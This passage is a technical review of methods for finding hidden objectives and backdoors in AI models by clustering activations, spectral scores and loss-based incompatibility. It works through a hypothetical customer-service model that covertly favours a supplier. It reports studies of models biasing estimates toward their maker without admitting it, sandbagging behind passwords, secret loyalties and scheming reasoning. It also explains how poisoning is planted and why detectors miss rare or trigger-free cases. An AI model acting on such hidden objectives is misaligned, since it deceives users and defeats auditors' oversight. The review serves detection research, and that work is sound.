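# Detecting hidden secondary objectives by how a model partitions its inputs

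## What is a hidden secondary objective, and why might it divide a model's inputs?

A hidden secondary objective is a task or goal that an AI model serves besides its stated one, and that nobody has disclosed to its users or overseers. People searching for such an objective usually don't know in advance what it is. One family of methods therefore runs a large set of inputs through the model and partitions them, which means dividing them into groups according to how the model handles them. The aim is for the hidden-task inputs, those on which the hidden objective affects what the model does, to end up in a group of their own, where an auditor can read them and work out what they have in common.

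Suppose a company uses a customer-service model to answer questions about spare parts. Of the 1,000 messages it receives, 50 mention one supplier that the model quietly favours. In its replies to those 50, the model recommends the supplier's parts when cheaper ones would do and plays down complaints about late delivery. Each reply looks reasonable on its own. An auditor who reads a random sample will probably notice nothing, and an auditor who suspects favouritism still has to guess whom it benefits. But if the model's internal processing differs between the 50 messages and the other 950, a program might separate the 50 without anyone having to guess which supplier is favoured.

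Something close to this happens in ordinary released models. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested prompts in which a user asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years and mentions in passing a possible investment in an AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was a competitor. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected their estimate. OpenAI's GPT models did not show this bias. The researchers found it by asking the same question many times and changing only the company's name, which works if someone already suspects that company names matter. Because they compared distributions of answers, they could not tell whether any single answer was biased. They also don't claim that Claude pursues Anthropic's interests outside these tests,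 so "objective" may be too strong a word for what they found.

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) use "hidden intentions" to mean covert, goal-directed patterns in a model's outputs, whether someone planted them or training produced them by accident. One of their ten categories is commercial manipulation, as when a cooking assistant names a branded appliance without disclosing a sponsor. For each category they wrote five prompts likely to elicit the behaviour and tried them on three publicly available models, and every model showed the behaviour at least once. These results establish that such behaviour exists, but not how common it is. The behaviour also appeared in some runs and not others, which is a problem for any method that sorts inputs, because the same message may be a hidden-task input in one run and an ordinary one in the next.

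### Backdoors, conditional behaviours and objectives

Several different things go under the name of hidden behaviour, and they differ in how neatly they should divide a model's inputs.

| Kind | What sets it off | In the supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | A fixed cue (the trigger), always with the same output | Any message containing a certain part number draws the reply "order from this supplier" |
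| Conditional behaviour with a flexible trigger | A type of situation, in many possible wordings | The model favours the supplier whenever a customer is choosing between brands |
| Second task learned alongside the first | Depends on the task; possibly every input | The model also signals, through its choice of words, which customers might switch supplier |
| Objective pursued across many situations | Anything that bears on the goal | The model promotes the supplier's sales wherever it can, even in replies to messages that never mention it |

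Backdoors are by far the best-studied kind of hidden secondary objective. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues describe a standard case in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). An attacker takes pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them, labels them as speed-limit signs, and adds them to the training data of a sign-reading network. The network learns to read ordinary signs correctly and to misread any stop sign with the sticker. The sticker is called the trigger, and the added pictures are called poisoned examples. If F is the network that clean data would have produced and F′ is the poisoned one, the attacker wants F′(x) = F(x) on every input without the trigger, and F′(x) = the attacker's chosen label on inputs from the targeted class that have it.

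Work on flexible triggers began with a single-word trigger. Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained "quirky" language models that make systematic errors if and only if the word "Bob" appears in the prompt. The model's output still varies with the question because it applies a faulty rule rather than giving a fixed response. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, widened the trigger to 16 "Bob-like" names. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, went further with a model that quotes Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books.

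*On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (2020) gives an unusually pure example of a second task learned alongside the first. Its method trains one network on a public task and a secret task together by minimising the sum of their losses, L = L(public) + L(secret). The tasks share parameters, but the secret task uses them in a different order, which only someone with the key can reproduce.

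*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes a spectrum from backdoors to full secret loyalty, in which a model covertly advances someone's interests in a wide range of circumstances. The paper's own models fall between the two. Most tests of grouping methods use backdoors, some use flexible triggers, and very few use objectives nearly as broad as those in the last row of the table.

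Nearly all of these experiments rely on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can check whether a detection method finds it. The term comes from biology, where laboratories study fruit flies or mice in place of the organism they care about. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by researchers at Anthropic, argued for building such models because there was almost no strong evidence about AI systems that trick their training process or their operators.

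### What an auditor can measure

A neural network turns an input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous ones. One layer may produce thousands of activations for a single message, so we can treat the message as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Messages that the model processes similarly tend to be close together in this space.

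The loss measures how far the model's output is from the training target. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment in the target text, averaged over the text. A fragment given probability 0.5 contributes about 0.69, and one given 0.05 contributes about 3.0. If an auditor used neutral replies as the target, the supplier model might show a higher loss on the 50 messages than on similar messages about other firms, because it tends to give a different reply.

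A gradient lists, for each of the model's parameters, how fast and in which direction the loss on one example would change if that parameter moved slightly. If two examples' gradients point the same way, the same small adjustment to the model would reduce the loss on both. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model uses the same mechanisms for them.

Clustering is the step that turns such measurements into groups. The most common method is k-means, where k is the number of groups that the user asks for:

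1. Choose k points as starting centres, often at random.
2. Assign each input to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the inputs assigned to it, and go back to step 2 until the assignments stop changing.

This procedure always returns k groups. Chen and colleagues, who used k = 2, point out that it splits the data in two whether or not anything is wrong with the data. It might split the 1,000 messages into refund requests and technical questions, with the 50 scattered across both. So the auditor also needs to test whether a split is real. One test is the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are clearly separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

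### From hidden task to visible group

All these methods depend on a chain of inference. The hidden task needs extra computation, which occurs only on some inputs and leaves a measurable difference. The inputs with that difference form a group, and the group indicates what the task is. Chen and colleagues make the core of this argument for backdoors. A backdoored model gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label as a real speed-limit sign, but for different reasons, and that difference should be visible in the activations.

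The Alignment Research Center (ARC) extended this beyond backdoors. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. A diamond may appear on camera because it is there or because a thief has tampered with the cameras, and the prediction is the same either way. ARC proposes learning the normal reason for the prediction, then checking whether that reason still applies in each new case. An input counts as an outlier if the model handles it abnormally, regardless of how unusual the input itself looks.

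Any link in the chain can fail. If, for illustration, each of the five links had an independent 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Success at one step is therefore weak evidence that the whole chain holds.

The extra computation that a hidden objective requires may be tiny. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) argues that models that behave well in training only to gain power later must do reasoning that honest models can skip. In his toy estimate, a network performs up to 10,000 sequential steps on each input, and the extra reasoning takes ten of them, or 0.1% of the computation. He calls the calculation hazy and adds that a model might store a conclusion instead of deriving it each time.

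The extra work is sometimes visible. In another test by Betley and colleagues, a user asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and added that an estimate of 40 million or less would send money to a good cause. In one Claude model's reasoning summary, the estimate fell from 54 million to 48, 41 and then 36 million, alongside repeated claims of honesty. The models also tended to reason for longer when their first estimate fell on the wrong side of the threshold. This suggests that messages for which the supplier's part really is the best choice may need no special processing, and the 50 would then split among themselves.

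A hidden objective divides a model's inputs only if it affects some of them and not others. A model that looks for chances to act on its objective may have to look every time. Carlsmith expects schemers to repeat such checks, and a check that runs on all 1,000 messages separates none of them until it finds something. Some behaviours are also widespread. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 test models, includes flattery that shows up in many replies as well as loyalties that surface only in particular contexts. In the network with a secret key, reordering the parameters switches on the second task, so without the key, no input to the public network would stand out.

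A small trigger can change a network's representations only slightly. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), when the trigger is a single altered pixel in a small photograph, the network's representations of poisoned and ordinary images do not separate well.

Even if a hidden objective makes a model process some inputs differently, those inputs may not form a distinct group, because other differences between inputs may be larger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports overlapping silhouette scores for sets of images with and without backdoor samples, and some clean sets scored higher.

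The 50 messages share a supplier's name and probably a vocabulary, so they might also cluster in the activations of a model with no hidden objective. Johnston and colleagues had a similar problem with the original quirky datasets, where every normal prompt carried the name "Alice". A detector could do well by relying on the name instead of on how the model reached its answer. When they replaced the two names with many, detection got worse or failed to improve on every dataset but one, so part of the earlier success had apparently come from the text of the prompts. An auditor who finds the supplier group therefore still has to show that the model treats its members differently, for instance by comparing the model with a reference model assumed to lack the hidden behaviour.

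### What the auditor has to work with

How much of the chain an auditor can test depends on what the auditor holds, and published methods assume very different things.

Some auditors have the training data with the hidden-task examples still in it. Chen and colleagues study this situation, with an attacker who can alter part of the training data but has no control over the training process. The auditor runs the whole dataset through the trained network and looks for a group of examples that doesn't belong. For the supplier model, the auditor's dataset would have to include the conversations that taught it the favouritism, but the auditor wouldn't need to know which ones they were.

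Other auditors have a trusted set of inputs on which they know the model behaves as intended. They learn what normal handling looks like on this set and flag departures from it. Johnston and colleagues, for example, fitted their detectors to easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names, some Alice-like and some not. This method can raise false alarms, because new inputs can be unusual for reasons unrelated to a hidden objective, such as being harder.

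An auditor who has only the finished model must also provide the inputs. ARC expects recognising a triggered input when it arrives to be "radically easier" than examining a model "at rest". One reason is that triggered inputs can be rare. If 5% of real messages mention the supplier and the auditor can draw on real traffic, 59 random messages give a 95% chance of including at least one that mentions it. If the objective affects one message in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 messages for the same chance of finding one affected message, and more to find a group. Haselhorst and colleagues criticise most earlier defences for assuming access to things such an auditor cannot have: the shape of the trigger, the poisoned training set, or labelled examples of the behaviour.

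In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it, which tests how well auditors do when they don't know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game about sandbagging, the concealment of a model's true abilities during tests. A red team trained five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign, though the red team could give them distracting habits such as double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers, and a referee judged its evidence. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three benign models and missing one of the sandbaggers. With a further 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

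The benign models matter because an odd but harmless habit can also divide a model's inputs. Taylor and colleagues are unsure how far such results apply to flaws that nobody trained in deliberately. Behaviour that is trained in directly may be better hidden than behaviour that arises by accident during training, but behaviour locked behind a password may be easier to bring out than behaviour that follows from a model's own goals.

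## Can activations separate hidden-task inputs from ordinary ones?

Activations are the most direct place to look for differences in how a model handles hidden-task and ordinary inputs. In 2018 two research groups showed that an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can use activations to find planted training examples. Both groups assumed that the auditor has the training data, including the planted examples. Their methods worked very well on backdoors that an attacker plants by mislabelling several percent of a class. Results have been much less consistent in later work with rarer planted examples, varied triggers, and models of code and language.

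### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that training makes a trigger conspicuous inside the network. A sticker that always goes with the label "speed limit" is an excellent clue to that label, so the network learns to respond to it strongly. Images that hardly differ as pictures may then lie far apart in the later layers. If the poisoned examples in a class all shift in the same direction, they stretch that class's cloud of points along it. This stretching is the spectral signature, and the auditor looks for it as follows:

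1. Train the network on the whole dataset, poisoned examples included, and record one layer's activations for every example.
2. Take one class at a time, average its activations, and subtract the average from each example's activations. This centres the cloud on zero.
3. Find the direction along which the centred points vary most. If each row of a matrix holds one example's centred activations, this direction is the matrix's top right singular vector, v.
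4. Score each example by its squared projection, ((activations − average) · v)². This is the square of its distance from the average, counting only distance along v.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples from the class.
6. Retrain the network from scratch on what remains.

In step 5, the auditor must decide how many examples to remove. Tran and colleagues assume an upper limit, ε, on the share of examples that the attacker planted, and remove the top 1.5ε to allow for error. If ε is 0.05, the auditor of the supplier model would remove 75 of the 1,000 messages. An auditor who wanted to know what the model was doing would read those 75 instead of deleting them.

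### How far apart do the groups have to be?

Tran and colleagues also worked out when the method should succeed. Suppose that a share ε of the examples comes from a hidden group, W, and the rest from an ordinary group, D, and let μ be the average over both. The groups are ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t meets both of these conditions:

- for x drawn from D, Pr(|(x − μ) · v| > t) < ε
- for x drawn from W, Pr(|(x − μ) · v| < t) < ε

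In words, less than a fraction ε of the ordinary examples lie beyond the threshold, and less than a fraction ε of the hidden-task examples fall short of it. With 50 hidden-task messages in 1,000, ε is 0.05. If we treat the probabilities as exact proportions, at least 48 of the 50 lie beyond the threshold, along with at most 47 of the other 950. An auditor who read every message beyond the threshold would therefore find that at least about half were hidden-task messages.

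The groups are sure to be separable in this sense if the squared distance between their averages is large enough:

‖μ(D) − μ(W)‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With distances measured in units of σ, the squared distance for the 50 messages must be at least 6/0.05 = 120, which means a distance of at least about 11. If the objective were 50 times rarer, affecting only one message in 1,000, the squared distance would have to be at least 6,000 and the distance about 77, or seven times as large.

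Rarity matters because v points in the direction of greatest variance. A hidden group adds ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between the two averages to the variance along the line joining them. If the group makes up 5% of messages and the distance is 11, it adds about 5.7, while the ordinary variance in any direction is at most 1, so v points roughly along that line. If the group makes up one message in 1,000 at the same distance, it adds only 0.12, and v will probably reflect something else, such as the difference between refund requests and technical questions.

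The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, so groups may separate at smaller distances. The condition also assumes unlimited data. Their version for a finite sample replaces the 6 with a 10 and requires a number of examples that grows roughly with the number of activations divided by ε. A thousand messages with several thousand activations each would probably be far too few.

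### Tests on photographs

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They marked images from one class with a trigger (a single coloured pixel, an X or an L) and added them to another class, labelling planes as birds, for example, or cars as cats. Each attack added 250 or 500 images, equal to 5% or 10% of the class. They picked four pairs of classes by hand and four at random. In most runs the network gave the attacker's label to about 90% or more of the test images with the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92–93%.

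The stretching appeared in the singular values, which measure how much the points spread along each direction. Adding the mislabelled planes to the birds raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, and adding mislabelled cars to the cats raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. But even without the planes, the birds varied almost as much in a second direction as in the first, with a singular value of 1,116. Because of these large natural differences among birds, a smaller batch of planes might not have determined v.

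In nearly all runs, ten or fewer of the planted images remained after the removal step. The worst case was a one-pixel attack that added 250 plane images to the bird class, 57 of which remained. Even then, the retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of planes with the trigger as birds, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images.

Two controls support the idea that the network's own processing produced the separation. The same analysis failed to detect the trigger when applied to raw pixels, as did simpler statistics on the activations, such as their overall size. Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a single class of "pets" to see whether a more varied class would hide the planted images. When they added cars labelled as pets, the method still removed every one. So natural variety doesn't necessarily defeat the method, at least when the planted images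 make up 5% or more of the class and come from a very different class.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues used clustering instead of a single direction. They took activations from the last hidden layer, just before the output, because including earlier layers made detection worse on their images of digits. They grouped the examples by the label the network gave them and handled each group separately. They reduced each example's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which describes data using components that are as statistically independent as possible, and then used k-means to split each group into two clusters. They reduced the activations first because k-means depends on distances, which become less informative when there are very many dimensions.

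Since k-means returns two groups even for clean data, the auditor still has to decide whether either group is suspicious. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests for this.

The auditor trains a new network on everything except the suspicious group, then uses it to classify that group. A network that never saw the stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits should classify them as stop signs. The auditor counts how many examples in the group the new network assigns to their label from the training data, and divides that by the number it assigns to the most common other label. A ratio below 1 counts as evidence of poisoning.

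Clean classes tended to split into two groups of similar size, while poisoned classes split into a large ordinary group and a small planted one. If the auditor is confident that an attacker could have planted at most, say, 20% of a class, a group smaller than that is suspicious.

Chen and colleagues treat a high silhouette score as a sign of poisoning. They suggest a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15, or a comparison with clean data if the auditor has some.

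They ran all three tests on ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version:

| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio after retraining | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 316 |
| Size of the smaller group | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Retraining separated poisoned from clean classes by a wide margin, but it requires a full training run for every group the auditor wants to check. The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes overlapped, and one class of traffic signs scored 0.09 whether or not it was poisoned.

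Clustering the activations separated poisoned inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack put a small pattern in the corner of an image and relabelled the image as the next digit up. With 10% of each class poisoned, accuracy was 99.97%, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. On traffic signs, accuracy was 100% when poisoned images made up 15% or 33% of the target class. It was also 100% on film reviews, where the attack added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative, until they made up 10% of the negative class.

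These are large shares. Chen and colleagues couldn't get the traffic-sign backdoor to work at all with 10% or less of the class poisoned, so their results provide little evidence about rare hidden tasks.

Chen and colleagues' explanation of their results also limits how far those results apply to hidden objectives. A stop sign with a sticker still looks mostly like a stop sign, and the network has to distinguish stop signs from speed limits to do its stated job. As a result, the activations for the planted images land near those for real stop signs, away from the class the images were added to. When Chen and colleagues merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class, planted 4s, 5s and 6s stood out clearly, but the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another because the network had never needed to tell them apart.

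So a good part of the separation comes from the stated task. The supplier model's stated task doesn't separate the 50 messages this way, because they are ordinary questions about spare parts that get slightly biased answers, not a distinct class that the model has learned to recognise. The model also writes free text, so an auditor has no labels for sorting the inputs before looking for outliers. The auditor would have to either pool all 1,000 messages, in which case differences in topic may outweigh the difference between affected and ordinary messages, or invent categories, which may scatter the affected messages.

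### Making a weak signal visible

Spectral signatures fail when harmless differences among ordinary inputs cause more variation than the hidden task does. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this happens often. In their image experiments, planted examples commonly differed from ordinary ones along a direction in which ordinary examples varied little, so the direction of greatest variation, which the auditor relies on, was a different one.

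Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the data so that ordinary examples vary equally in every direction. For example, ordinary messages might have a standard deviation of 10 along a direction that reflects topic and 0.5 along a second direction. If the hidden objective shifts the 50 messages by 5 along the second direction, the total variance there is about 1.4, compared with 100 along the topic direction, so v points along the topic direction. Whitening divides each direction by its ordinary standard deviation. The shift becomes 10 units, the variance along the second direction rises to about 5.8, and the variance along the topic direction falls to 1, so v now points along the direction that reflects the hidden task.

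To whiten the activations, the auditor has to know how ordinary messages vary, but the data also contain hidden-task messages. If the auditor whitens with the variance of the whole mixture, every direction has a variance of 1 and none stands out. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the covariance, a table of how much the activations vary separately and together. The estimator assumes that ordinary activations follow a bell-shaped distribution. It finds combinations of activations that vary more than such a distribution allows, discards the most extreme points, and repeats until no combination varies too much.

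A reliable estimate needs many more examples than dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 activations per image and only 5,000 images per class, so they first reduced the data to its leading directions. No fixed number of directions worked for every attack, so they tried a range and kept the number that gave the highest average outlier score after whitening.

The outlier score comes from Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. Its name refers to a formula that physicists use for quantum states, and the method runs on ordinary computers. Dong and colleagues wanted a score that would still work when outliers are of several kinds. Scoring by the top direction alone can miss outliers that lie in other directions, while scoring by total distance from the average can miss a group whose members are all shifted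 slightly the same way. The quantum entropy score is a compromise between the two. In SPECTRE's version, an example with whitened activations h gets the score

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Σ is the covariance of the whitened data, ‖Σ‖ is the data's largest variance in any direction, I is the identity matrix (the covariance that perfectly whitened ordinary data would have), and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The auditor chooses α. At α = 0, every direction counts equally and the score depends only on distance. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction. Both papers recommend α = 4, at which variances of 6, 3.5 and 1 along three directions would give weights of about 55, 7 and 1.

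This could matter for a hidden objective that affects replies in more than one way. The supplier model might steer some customers on price and reassure others about late deliveries, and each kind of reply could shift the activations differently. Hayase and colleagues tested a simple analogue, an attack that used one trigger pixel on half of the 250 planted images and a different pixel on the other half. After whitening, scoring by the top direction missed 97 of the 250 and scoring by distance missed 69. The quantum entropy score with α = 4 missed 30.

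The next table compares the three methods on CIFAR-10 against an attack that adds a single trigger pixel to truck images and labels them as deer. There were 5,000 real deer images. Hayase and colleagues helped activation clustering by identifying which of its two groups had more planted images.

| Planted images | Success of the backdoor with no defence | Found by spectral signatures | Found by activation clustering | Found by SPECTRE |
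|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 2 | 59 |
| 31 | 8% | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Spectral signatures stop working as the number of planted images falls from 500 to 125, though 125 are still enough for the backdoor to work well. With 125, the method removed only real deer images, and retraining raised the backdoor's success rate from 63% to 83%. SPECTRE kept working until there were too few planted images to create a backdoor. Part of its gain comes from the robust estimate. Of 250 planted images, the full method found 249, a version that whitened with the ordinary covariance found 203, and a version without whitening found 131.

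Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, proved a result that helps explain why rare examples remain detectable. They assumed that the activations of both groups follow bell-shaped distributions and that the hidden group is more compact. After robust whitening, the distance needed for detection then grows only with the square root of log(1/ε), where ε is the hidden group's share of the examples, apart from a term that depends on the hidden group's spread. Reducing ε from 5% to 0.1% increases the required distance by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of seven under the condition of Tran and colleagues.

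The number of examples that Wang and colleagues' guarantee requires grows with the square of the number of dimensions and with 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors. A task that is 50 times rarer would therefore need about 125,000 times as many examples. Few auditors could collect that many, so the guarantee is of little practical use for very rare objectives. Hayase and colleagues' experiments suggest that SPECTRE can work with far fewer examples, though only on the attacks they tried.

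Even there, all three methods failed in some cases when Hayase and colleagues repeated the test with ten other pairs of classes. In one case, the attack labelled dogs as cats, marked each of the 125 planted images with one of three different trigger pixels, and put all three on the test images. SPECTRE found one of the 125, and the backdoor worked 67% of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the two groups at an earlier layer, so the layer they examined no longer showed the difference. An auditor who doesn't know the hidden task can't know which layer to examine either.

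A defender trying to remove a backdoor can fail by missing even a few examples. Wang and colleagues trained a model over thousands of rounds on data from many contributors, 3% of whom were malicious. Every existing defence they tried eventually failed to stop the backdoor, including two based on SPECTRE. An auditor who wants to read the suspicious group can miss more examples, because 30 of the supplier model's 50 messages would probably reveal as much as all 50.

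### Code and language models

Recent results are more mixed, even on photographs. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combined the two 2018 methods and tested them on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. Clustering caught none of the planted images. The spectral score had an AUROC of 0.545, where 0.5 is chance, and the paper doesn't explain why. In 2018, Tran and colleagues found nearly every planted image at what looks like the same poisoning rate, but their 10% was a share of one class, so the two rates may not be comparable.

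In the most thorough recent test, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise Python functions in plain English. They planted a backdoor that made the models describe any function containing a trigger as one that loads safely from disk. The triggers were changes that didn't affect what the code does, such as adding lines that do nothing or renaming variables. Some attacks used the same change every time, some generated it at random from a template, and some adapted it to the surrounding code. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

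Work on code models usually scores each example along the ten leading directions instead of one. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) reports that adding directions helps. Le and colleagues tried 28 settings against each of nine attacks, varying the number of directions, the share of examples removed, and the model that supplied the activations (CodeBERT or CodeT5). They report that the usual setting was not the best for six of the attacks.

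The choice of cleaning setting sometimes made a large difference. With 5% of the data poisoned and triggers from a random template, the backdoor still worked every time after cleaning with the usual setting, but only 4% of the time with the best one. With 10% poisoned and the same kind of trigger, the backdoor worked at least 99% of the time whatever the setting.

The best number of directions to use depends on how rare the planted examples are. At 1% poisoning, the backdoor survived 11% of the time on average when the auditor used ten or more directions, and 98% of the time with three or fewer. This fits the theory, since a rare group adds little variance and is unlikely to determine the top direction. At 5% and 10%, Le and colleagues recommend fewer directions, but the differences were small compared with the uncertainty.

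Le and colleagues chose the best settings by retraining the model and measuring how often the trigger still worked, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could not do. They recommend a measure that takes less compute, the share of the remaining examples that are clean, but calculating it requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

These figures may also understate how well the method sorts inputs. At 5% and 10% poisoning, the share of planted examples the method caught had almost no correlation with whether the backdoor survived. A setting can therefore catch most of the planted examples and still fail as a defence, because the ones it misses are enough to maintain the backdoor.

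With CodeBERT, the planted functions that the detector missed tended to be longer and more complex than those it caught, while with CodeT5 they tended to be shorter and simpler. Ordinary features of the code were evidently mixed up with the trigger's effect on the activations, and differently in each model.

Le and colleagues also ran a smaller test on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent language model for code. At 1% poisoning, using 50 directions instead of 10 cut the backdoor's success rate from 25% to 12.5% for adaptive triggers and from 100% to 50% for template triggers, but left it at 100% for the fixed trigger. The simplest trigger was the hardest to remove, so we can't assume that detection gets steadily harder as hidden behaviour becomes more flexible.

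All these attacks use a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested activation clustering on poisoned code without one, which is closer to an objective with no fixed cue. The tests covered three models, four versions of the clustering procedure, and poisoning rates from 5% to 20%. Clustering either missed many of the poisoned samples or threw out large amounts of clean data, and it also raised false alarms on clean datasets. The paper concludes that without an explicit trigger, poisoned samples leave no distinct pattern in the activations. If that holds more widely, the high accuracy reported in 2018 depended on the trigger as well as the mislabelling.

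Chat models raise a further difficulty because their inputs differ in many ways. *Watch the Weights* (2025) studies a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger, and records activations from every layer as the model begins its reply to 313 harmful prompts and 313 harmless ones with similar wording. The model has to distinguish harmful from harmless requests to do its stated job, so that difference may well affect the activations more than the trigger does. The paper notes that real prompts would be noisier and more varied than these.

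Some researchers have stopped using activations for this purpose. *GradSentry* (2026) analyses gradients, while *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) groups training examples by the words in their responses. Poisoned responses cluster together because they repeat the same malicious content, while ordinary ones vary. According to the paper, the groups may be hard to separate at injection rates of about 1%, which are enough to plant a backdoor, so it filters the data before clustering. Grouping by words suits backdoors with a stock response, but the supplier model tailors each reply to the question, so its replies might share little beyond the supplier's name.

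Language models' internal representations can still hold enough information to identify planted training examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) shows this most clearly, in a test on three language models fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions, 5% of them poisoned. Given a prompt that triggered the backdoor, its method used the model's representations to trace the behaviour to the training examples responsible, with nearly 100% precision. But the auditor has to supply that prompt, which for the supplier model would mean already having a message that brings out the favouritism and recognising the reply as biased.

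## Can differences in loss separate hidden-task inputs from ordinary ones?

Activations show how a trained network handles an example. An auditor can also track the loss on that example during training to see how quickly the network learned it, or compare models trained on different data to see which other examples helped. If a hidden task requires something that ordinary examples don't teach, hidden-task examples should differ from ordinary ones on these measures.

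### Groups that don't help each other

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) starts from the idea that planted and ordinary examples are incompatible, meaning that training on either set shouldn't make a model any better at the other. For example, a network that learns to classify stickered stop signs as speed limit signs learns nothing useful about plain stop signs.

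To measure this without separate test data, they define the self-expansion error, which is the error that a model makes on a whole set after training on a random part of it:

ε(S | T; α) = the average, over random samples S′, of the error on S after training on S′

Each S′ contains a fraction α of S and T combined, drawn class by class. When T is empty, the notation shortens to ε(S; α). A low value means a small sample is enough to learn the rest of the set, so the set is easy and fairly uniform. T is incompatible with S if adding T to the pool doesn't reduce the error on S (ε(S | T; α) ≥ ε(S; α)).

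Suppose the training data for the supplier model include 50 biased conversations, and the auditor compares them with 50 similar ordinary ones. The auditor sets α to one half and counts an error whenever a model recommends a different part from the one in the training reply. With invented figures, the results might be:

| Training sample drawn from | Errors on the 50 biased | Errors on the 50 ordinary | Self-expansion error |
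|---|---|---|---|
| Biased conversations only | 5 | – | 10% |
| Ordinary conversations only | – | 3 | 6% |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 15% |

Mixing the two kinds makes the model worse at both, so the set with the lowest error is unmixed. Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a dataset consists of two incompatible groups, then among the subsets with the lowest possible self-expansion error, a smallest one lies entirely within one group.

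The error on a mixed subset is the average of the errors on its A part and its B part, weighted by their sizes. Because the groups are incompatible, training the model on either part alone gives an error on that part no higher than training on the mixture does. So for at least one part, training on it alone gives an error no higher than the mixture's. That part is also smaller than the mixture, so the mixture can't be a smallest best subset.

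This works only if A and B are completely incompatible, meaning that no subset of either group reduces the error on any subset of the other. The assumption has to cover every subset because nobody knows in advance which examples the best one will contain. Suppose the biased conversations also contained good advice about which parts fit which machines, and training on both kinds cut the errors to three on biased conversations and two on ordinary ones. The mixed set would then have an error of 5%, lower than either group alone, so the method would not separate them.

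Jin and colleagues prove complete incompatibility for one artificial backdoor in a linear classifier. For neural networks, they measured incompatibility on CIFAR-10 by adding planted images to a sample of clean ones. The more planted images they added, the further accuracy on the clean images fell. One type of attack distorts images of a single class and adds a patch but leaves the labels correct. With that attack, accuracy rose on the distorted class and fell on the others. Some planted images apparently helped with some ordinary ones, which complete incompatibility rules out. The full defence still stopped 41 of 45 attacks of this type, although 13 of the 45 barely worked even without a defence.

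### Inverse Self-Paced Learning

Finding the best subset exactly is impractical, because it would mean training models on samples from every possible subset. Jin and colleagues approximate the search with an algorithm called Inverse Self-Paced Learning. With 1,000 training conversations and their settings, it would run roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random quarter of the current set, which at first means 250 of the 1,000 conversations.
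2. Train the model on this sample.
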